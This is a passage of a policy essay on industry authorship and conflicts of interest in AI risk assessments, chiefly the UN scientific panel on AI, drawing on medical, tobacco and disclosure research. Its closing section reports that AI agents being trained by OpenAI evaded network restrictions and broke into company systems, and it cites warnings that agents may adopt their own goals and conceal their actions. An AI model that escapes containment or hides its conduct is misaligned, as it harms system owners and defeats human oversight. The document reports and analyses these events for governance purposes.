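Pouget and colleagues suggest that, instead of relying on industry authors, trusted intermediaries could collect evaluation results, deployment statistics and evidence of real-world effects from companies. These intermediaries, perhaps the government institutes that test AI models, would filter, aggregate or anonymise the data before publication. Reporting requirements could push companies to take part, and legal safe harbours could protect those that did. Independent academics would keep editorial control of the assessment.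 Pouget and colleagues warn that legal worries and competition could still influence what companies choose to share.

The need for access to company information is a better argument for requiring companies to disclose it than for including industry authors. Employees cannot release most of the missing facts without their employer's permission, and a company willing to release them can do so without having an author on the panel.

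An industry seat need not go to an employee, either. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law (ECNL, 2025) proposed a compromise in which the private sector would nominate independent experts to the UN Panel. That would give companies a say in who writes, though the experts might hesitate to offend the companies that nominated them.

### The Oxford Martin design

The most detailed attempt to divide these roles came from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative while governments were negotiating the UN resolution. Morse, Trager and Lall (2025), in *AIGI Proposal for UN Independent Scientific Panel on AI*, proposed a council of 40 member states that would approve the experts and the final report. Industry would have a different role at each level below it:

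- An Expert Committee of 15 to 20 people would draft the annual report. Anyone with ongoing direct ties to industry or government, or significant indirect ones, would be ineligible.
- An industry advisory council would meet at least three times a year and comment on the working draft. Its members would come from large developers, smaller firms, and companies that build applications or deploy AI.
- Four working groups, each with 15 to 20 outside experts, would write specialised reports on which the committee would base the annual one. Each group could include up to three people with ties to industry.

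The committee keeps company employees away from the final wording. A footnote excludes current employees of companies and governments, and consultants who earn significant sums from them, but explicitly allows former employees. Allowing them is a sensible way to find expertise, since a researcher who left a lab last month may know more about current practice than any academic. But that researcher may still own shares in the lab or hope to return, as Clara did. The footnote doesn't mention shares or research funding, so someone would have to decide whether Ben's computing credits were a significant indirect tie.

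Former employees may not be free to talk, either. In 2024 OpenAI faced criticism over exit agreements under which departing staff could lose their vested equity if they disparaged the company. OpenAI said it would drop the terms. Duties to protect trade secrets usually continue after someone leaves.

The industry council deals with the flow of information. Morse and colleagues think companies may share more if they meet the experts regularly. That is plausible, but the design doesn't require them to share more, and a company may be reluctant to describe a safety failure in front of its competitors. The council could add footnotes to the annual report only by unanimous vote. That would stop one firm from attaching its own rebuttal, but any footnotes would concern points on which the whole industry had a common interest, and readers might have most reason to be wary of those.

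Industry researchers in the working groups bring practical judgement to the drafting. Three people cannot outvote a group of 15 or 20, but the groups would work by consensus, so each of the three could withhold agreement, as a UN Panel member can. Morse and colleagues reduce this pressure with a norm that reports should include all credible positions, which lets a dissenter record a view without blocking everyone else's. A member of the independent committee would also chair each group.

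The proposal's summary gives the three places to people with industry ties, while the detailed text appears to have them share those places with people from civil society. The proposal also has no recusal rule, so a lab's employee could draft the passage on that lab's safeguards. With four groups, up to 12 people with industry ties could be authors, more than twice the five company employees on the actual UN Panel. Unlike those five, none of them would draft the annual report.

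### Would companies listen to a report they did not write?

Companies may take a report more seriously if their own people helped write it. This matters because most AI risk management is still voluntary, as Bengio and colleagues point out. Direct evidence is hard to get, since nobody can publish the same assessment twice with different authors. Supporters of industry participation therefore have to rely on precedents. The best is the Montreal Protocol, the 1987 treaty on chemicals that destroy the ozone layer.

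The treaty's Technology and Economic Assessment Panel advises governments on which uses of these chemicals industry can replace, and how soon. Specialist committees have covered refrigeration, foams, solvents and fire extinguishers. Many members came from companies that made or used the chemicals, and worked alongside experts from governments, universities and campaign groups. Members from electronics firms, for instance, knew which solvent substitutes worked in their own factories, and could bring other firms' solutions back to their companies.

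In 1987 governments agreed only to halve industrialised countries' use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) by the end of the century. By 1992 they had agreed to end production for most uses by 1996, partly because the panel's technical assessments indicated that substitutes were arriving quickly. Governments were also responding to new evidence of damage to the ozone layer.

Governments tightened the safeguards over time. Panel members serve as individuals under a code of conduct, their declarations of interest are public, and they may have to withdraw from matters where they have a conflict of interest. Governments, not the panel, decide the phase-out dates.

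The analogy with AI may fail because the ozone panel answered a different question. The treaty had already committed governments to cutting CFCs, so a company could profit by being first with a substitute, and firms that merely used CFCs had little reason to protect the producers. A separate panel, made up largely of atmospheric scientists, assessed the damage to the ozone layer. People who write AI assessments, by contrast, have to judge how dangerous a product is while its makers are still selling it. The precedent would fit better if they were asked which safeguards are practical and how soon developers could adopt them.

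*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (Casper and Mindermann, 2026) is closer in subject but weaker as a precedent for authorship. It sets out priorities that more than 100 participants from 13 countries had discussed. Its three lead writers were Casper, Mindermann and a writer from Concordia AI. The listed contributors include staff of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft, and of the Chinese developers Alibaba, ByteDance and Huawei, all in their individual capacities. No Chinese developers were involved in the review of the International AI Safety Report.

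The writing coordinators came from universities, non-profit organisations and a Singaporean government agency. Participants gave feedback on drafts over several rounds, so most of the company staff were closer to reviewers than to authors. Industry had more influence on the steering committee, which included Chris Meserole of the Frontier Model Forum, which leading AI developers founded.

The text was critical of AI developers despite industry participation. Casper and Mindermann write that existing methods could have prevented many recent AI incidents, and that developers need stronger incentives and accountability. But the project looked for research that competitors could agree to cooperate on. Company staff can endorse better safety tests more easily than a finding that their employer's latest model is unsafe.

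Industry authorship may also reduce a report's influence with other readers. The Global Digital Justice Forum, a civil society coalition, told the UN that the Panel should exclude "industry-backed stakeholders" and consult companies separately. Legislators already hear a great deal from AI companies. SiliconANGLE (2026), citing the AI Index, reported that industry's share of witnesses at US congressional hearings on AI has tripled since 2017, while the presence of academics has fallen sharply. An assessment written without company employees may be more useful to those legislators because they can check the companies' testimony against it.

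## Does industry employment or funding bias what gets written?

An author can bias an assessment without meaning to. Babcock, Loewenstein and colleagues (1995), in *Biased Judgments of Fairness in Bargaining*, gave pairs of participants the file of a lawsuit over a motorcycle accident. One played the plaintiff and the other the defendant, and both could earn a bonus by accurately predicting the judge's award, which could be as high as $100,000. When participants knew their role before they read the file, plaintiffs predicted about $18,500 more than defendants did. When they learned it only after reading, the gap was about $7,000. Knowing their role seems to have changed which facts struck participants as important, even though they could earn a bonus for accuracy.

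Employees of AI developers read the evidence with their jobs in mind. This could affect which topics they choose, including whether they mention a risk at all. Authors also decide whether to presume that a safeguard works until studies show otherwise, or that it fails until studies show it works. They have a choice of wording too. If three of ten published tests break a safeguard, an author could defensibly write that safeguards "can fail", that they "often fail" or that most tests found no failure, which is the version a company would much prefer.

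Employers may also want to review a text before it is published. Reuters reported in 2020 that Google had added a review for research papers on sensitive topics and asked some of its scientists to "strike a positive tone". A UN Panel member serves in a personal capacity, so the employer has no formal right to approve the Panel's text. But a member used to such reviews may still anticipate the employer's objections.

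Equity probably matters less at the largest firms, since one chapter is unlikely to move Microsoft's share price. Career prospects may matter more, because a researcher at one lab may well want their next job at another. Withdrawing from discussions of their current employer doesn't remove the incentive to favor possible future ones.

### Which way would it push?

Companies have a reason to play down AI risks, because alarming findings invite regulation, but some alarming findings also benefit them. Salvaggio (2026), in *How the UN's Scientific Panel Erases Human Responsibility for AI*, argues that warnings of human extinction work as "free advertising" for the power of the product. Strict rules can also give large firms an advantage, because they can absorb the cost more easily than small ones. A warning that nobody can recall a model once its weights are public hurts companies that release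 weights and helps those that sell access to closed models.

The direction of any bias therefore depends on the finding. Nearly every developer would prefer mild wording on failing safeguards, but developers would disagree about the wording on open weights.

A report can also favour the whole industry by describing AI as if nobody had made it. Salvaggio compares the definition of AI in the UN Panel's July report with earlier official definitions. The 2019 definition from the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, referred to "human-defined objectives". The Panel's definition refers to systems that "perceive, learn and act", and mentions neither objectives nor the people who set them. Salvaggio attributes this framing to Bengio's concern with existential risk, not to the company employees on the Panel. If he is right, wording that suits industry can come from an academic, so readers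 can't infer who influenced a text from who benefits from it.

### What medicine and tobacco research found

The largest body of evidence on sponsorship comes from medicine. *Industry sponsorship and research outcome* (Lundh, Lexchin and colleagues, 2017) is a Cochrane systematic review of studies of drugs and medical devices. It included 75 studies, which had compared more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Industry-sponsored research was 1.27 times as likely as other research to report that a treatment worked (95% confidence interval 1.19 to 1.37), and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion (1.19 to 1.51). So if 50 of 100 independent trials reached a favourable conclusion, about 67 of 100 sponsored ones would.

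Poor methods explain little of the gap. *Association of industry sponsorship and positive outcome in randomised controlled trials* reports that, in the 2012 edition of the review, sponsored and independent trials scored about the same on most measures of quality. One possible explanation for the gap was that authors drew conclusions their data did not justify.

The Cochrane review covers primary studies, not syntheses. A company that sponsors a trial can choose the comparison drug, the dose and the outcome to measure, which are choices that researchers writing an AI assessment don't make.

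*Industry Involvement and Transparency in the Most Cited Clinical Trials, 2019-2022* bears more directly on authorship. Among 409 industry-sponsored trials, results favoured the sponsor in 91.5% of those with at least one industry-affiliated author and 78.8% of those without. Industry authorship may not have caused the difference, since companies could be assigning their own staff to the trials they expect to succeed.

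Some studies find no effect. *Association between funding source, methodological quality and research outcomes* covers 67 trials of infant formula with added probiotics and similar ingredients, and reports no significant link between funder and conclusion. However, 32 of 40 industry-funded trials were positive, against seven of 11 with declared non-industry funding. The ratio of these two rates is about 1.26, close to Cochrane's, but 11 trials are too few to distinguish it from chance.

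Research on syntheses is scarcer but more relevant. Jørgensen, Hilden and Gøtzsche (2006) compared Cochrane reviews with industry-supported meta-analyses of the same drugs and found that the industry-supported ones reached more favourable conclusions. The estimated drug effects were similar on average, so the reviews differed mainly in what they recommended. Hansen, Lundh and colleagues (2019) pooled several such comparisons for Cochrane and found that systematic reviews whose authors had financial conflicts of interest were about twice as likely to reach favourable conclusions, though it remained uncertain whether their numerical results differed.

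The most striking case is passive smoking. Barnes and Bero (1998) collected 106 review articles on whether it harms health. Of the 31 by authors with ties to the tobacco industry, 29 concluded that it does not, compared with ten of the other 75. Like the UN Panel, the industry-affiliated reviewers were summarising other people's research on the dangers of a product. But tobacco companies had recruited many of them to cast doubt on the evidence, and the reviewers did not have to agree the text with dozens of independent colleagues. None of these studies measured how five company employees affect a report by 40 people.

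### Evidence from AI research

Studies of AI show how common industry ties are and what companies study, but not yet how ties change the text of an assessment. *Real-World Gaps in AI Governance Research* (Strauss, Moure and colleagues, 2025) compared 1,178 papers on safety and reliability from five AI developers and six American universities. The developers' research focused increasingly on alignment and testing before release, and less on problems after release, such as bias. An assessment based on this literature will have more research to draw on for some risks than for others, whoever writes it.

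Counts of industry ties usually rely on affiliations. *Conflicts of Interest in Published NLP Research 2000-2024* (2025), which covers research on language processing, classifies a paper as industry-affiliated if at least one author has a company affiliation. More than a quarter of all the papers met this criterion, as did more than a third of those from 2024. This method misses ties through grants, shares and computing credits.

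The best recent evidence on undisclosed industry ties comes from a neighbouring field. *Industry Influence in High-Profile Social Media Research* (2026) checked prominent papers by hand and found that half had discernible ties to industry, but only one in five disclosed any. When ties among reviewers and editors were included, only about one in five papers had probably stayed independent throughout. Papers with ties were also more likely to cover certain topics and had more influence than other papers. The study could not determine whether prominence attracts industry ties or the ties produce prominence.

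Policy papers on AI have the same problem. *A Path for Science- and Evidence-based AI Policy* (2024) had 17 authors, and *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (2025) identifies five with undisclosed company affiliations. The five included Meta's vice president of AI research and co-founders of AI companies such as Databricks and Together.ai. Their argument may still be right, but readers could not tell from the paper that regulation might affect these five authors' companies.

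### Academics with lab funding

An older survey, *The Grey Hoodie Project* (Abdalla and Abdalla, 2021), examined industry funding of computer science faculty at four leading North American universities. Among the AI researchers whose funding it could determine, more than half had received money from large technology companies. The share was much higher when the survey also counted past jobs and funding from earlier in their careers.

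Such totals combine ties that give a company very different amounts of leverage:

- A direct grant pays for students and staff. The academic has most to lose when renewal is near, and less if the money is already in the university's account.
- Computing credits may matter more than cash to someone whose experiments need large models. A developer can also let them lapse quietly.
- A dual post is a job. It may come with shares, and there is little reason to treat it more leniently than full-time employment. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI lists Silvio Savarese under both Salesforce and Stanford, so in his case readers can see the tie.
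- Past funding leaves no payment to lose, though the academic may hope for more.

According to *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* (2025), most researchers know that they should declare payments and shares, but they disagree about whether to declare past funding, collaboration and special access to data, and practice varies.

A rule that excluded all of these people would almost certainly leave enough authors in total. Even if it had disqualified four-fifths of the UN Panel's 2,600 or so applicants, about 520 would have remained for 40 seats. But some of those applicants would not have been good enough, and any shortage would be worst on particular subjects. Much of the research on the safeguards of frontier models depends on access, credits or grants from the developers. A lifetime rule could exclude many of the academics who know that subject best, and it would be hard on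 researchers in countries with little public money for computing. A rule that covered only people with dual posts or support that a company could still withdraw would exclude far fewer.

### Everyone else's interests

In April 2025, seven civil society organisations and three individual experts wrote to the diplomats negotiating the UN Panel. Their letter, ARTICLE 19's *Written Follow-Up from 2 April 2025 UN Stakeholder Consultation* (2025), called for "concrete strong safeguards to prevent corporate capture and/or state dominance". They wanted disclosure to continue after appointment, which the final resolution requires. They were at least as worried about governments as about companies. They objected to a "government-centric approach" to the Panel's composition and feared that governments could neutralise its findings. One signatory, the European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, had also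 proposed letting companies nominate independent experts, so the letter was hardly a call to exclude industry.

Academics who take no company money have interests too. Alarm about AI can help people who study its dangers win grants, and advocacy groups use it to raise funds. In *One Expert, Many Seats*, Kahl (2026) examines UK government funding for two organisations that Bengio founded. Mila was to receive a £720,000 contract, without competition, to support the International AI Safety Report. LawZero, his non-profit, won a research grant of up to £697,756 from a programme whose advisory board he sits on. A minister told the House of Lords that the board plays no part in choosing grants, and the money goes to LawZero, not to Bengio. Kahl presents these as questions for the institutions and makes no allegation against Bengio.

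Philanthropic donors may have investments, as Ahmed reported of donors close to the UN Panel. Critics have funders too. In July, Tucker and colleagues faulted the Panel for not building on existing rules such as the EU's AI Act, and disclosed that EU grants support their lab. By the standard they apply to the Panel, readers should know about the grants, though the grants don't make the criticism wrong.

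A team whose members have different interests may balance them out, provided those interests are known. *The wisdom of polarized crowds* (Shi, Teplitskiy and colleagues, 2019) offers some evidence for this, finding that Wikipedia articles tended to be better when their editors had politically diverse views. But those editors differed in opinion, whereas company employees may share an interest. Five employees of rival firms, for example, could all prefer a report that says little about liability. Consensus also doesn't average people's views. If one member objects to strong wording and another to weak wording, they may settle on something vague.

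### Does disclosure correct the bias?

In its FAQ, the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI presents disclosure, along with service in a personal capacity, as a way to keep its advice impartial. Experiments give reason to doubt that disclosure does this. In *The Dirt on Coming Clean* (Cain, Loewenstein and Moore, 2005), people estimated the value of coins in a jar with help from an adviser who had seen it more closely. Advisers suggested $16.48 on average when they earned more for accurate estimates. When they earned more for high estimates, they suggested $20.16 if the estimators didn't know about this incentive and $24.16 if they did. Disclosure may have made advisers feel free to exaggerate, or led them to exaggerate to offset the discounting they expected from estimators. Estimators did discount the advice, but too little, and their average estimate was higher with disclosure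 ($18.14) than without it ($16.81).

Experts do not reliably adjust well for disclosed conflicts of interest. John, Loewenstein and colleagues (2019) ran a randomised trial at a medical journal with 1,480 manuscripts, in which some peer reviewers saw the authors' conflicts of interest and others did not. The two groups gave almost the same quality ratings. By contrast, when Kesselheim and colleagues (2012) showed doctors summaries of invented drug trials, the doctors trusted industry-funded trials less, whether the trials were rigorous or weak.

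Readers would find it even harder to discount a paragraph that 40 people agreed on, because they don't know who wanted which word. Disclosure is more useful to whoever picks the drafting team, because that person can act on it before anyone writes.

### Evidence that comes from the developers

A team with no industry authors would still read the companies' papers. Tucker and colleagues pointed out in July that the UN Panel warns about developers testing their own systems, but relies heavily on evidence from developers and organisations close to them.

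For example, the July report has a box on the cyberattack abilities of Mythos, an Anthropic model. According to *Four Integrity Failures in UN Preliminary Report on AI*, a post on the security blog flyingpenguin, the claims about Mythos rest on three sources: a page by Anthropic's testers, Anthropic's announcement of Glasswing (its partner programme for the model), and a post by a participant in that programme at Mozilla. No Panel member on the published list works for Anthropic, so barring company employees would not have changed the sources.

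Authors can reduce the problem by stating who produced each result and whether anyone independent has repeated it. *The Risks of Industry Influence in Tech Research* proposes treating independence as a strength of a study, like any other feature of its method that reduces bias. For an unreleased model, however, there may be no independent result to cite.

### The brief on OpenAI's agents

The UN Panel's September 2026 brief is the best available test of these concerns. It covers AI agents that got around network restrictions and broke into parts of OpenAI's and Hugging Face's systems in mid-2026, while OpenAI was training and testing them on cybersecurity tasks. The Panel included employees of OpenAI's competitors Google DeepMind and Meta, and of its investor Microsoft.

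Neither the web page for the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Thematic Brief on AI Agents* nor the UN's press release, *Key Risk Factors for AI Loss of Control Came Together* (2026), names the brief's drafters or mentions recusals. The release quotes two panel members, Bengio and Qinghua Lu of CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, but does not identify either as a drafter. Kahl writes that the UN assessed members' interests before their nomination and agreed on steps such as recusal where necessary. This suggests that a procedure exists, but does not show whether anyone used it for this brief.

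The Panel faulted basic cybersecurity, stated in the press release that "the traditional model of safeguarding is unravelling", and warned that current training methods can lead agents to adopt goals of their own and conceal what they do. These severe conclusions show little sign that Microsoft's employee protected OpenAI.

The Panel's harsh criticism of OpenAI does not rule out other kinds of influence, because a competitor might welcome it. But the Panel also criticised how AI agents are trained in general, which applies to Google DeepMind and Meta too. Members who only wanted to hurt a rival would have done better to criticise only OpenAI's security.

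Tucker, Dignum and Ericson (2026), in *The UN's AI Panel Sees Misalignment. We See Corporate (Mis)Behavior*, suspect a subtler benefit to industry. They argue that the Panel treated a company's failure of oversight as a technical mystery about its model, that such stories help to hype AI, and that legal liability deserved more weight. Their description is partly unfair, since the brief attributes agents' behaviour to "deliberate corporate choices" and discusses liability, and the Panel's mandate bars it from prescribing policy. But they identify a way that a report can be alarming and still convenient for developers.

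The brief also depended on the companies for facts. The Panel drew on disclosures by OpenAI and Hugging Face, an independent investigation by the AI evaluator METR, and wider research. METR's work gave the Panel a partial check on OpenAI's account that no change in membership could have provided. To judge whether members' employers influenced the text, readers would need to know who wrote the drafts, who withdrew and what changed between versions.
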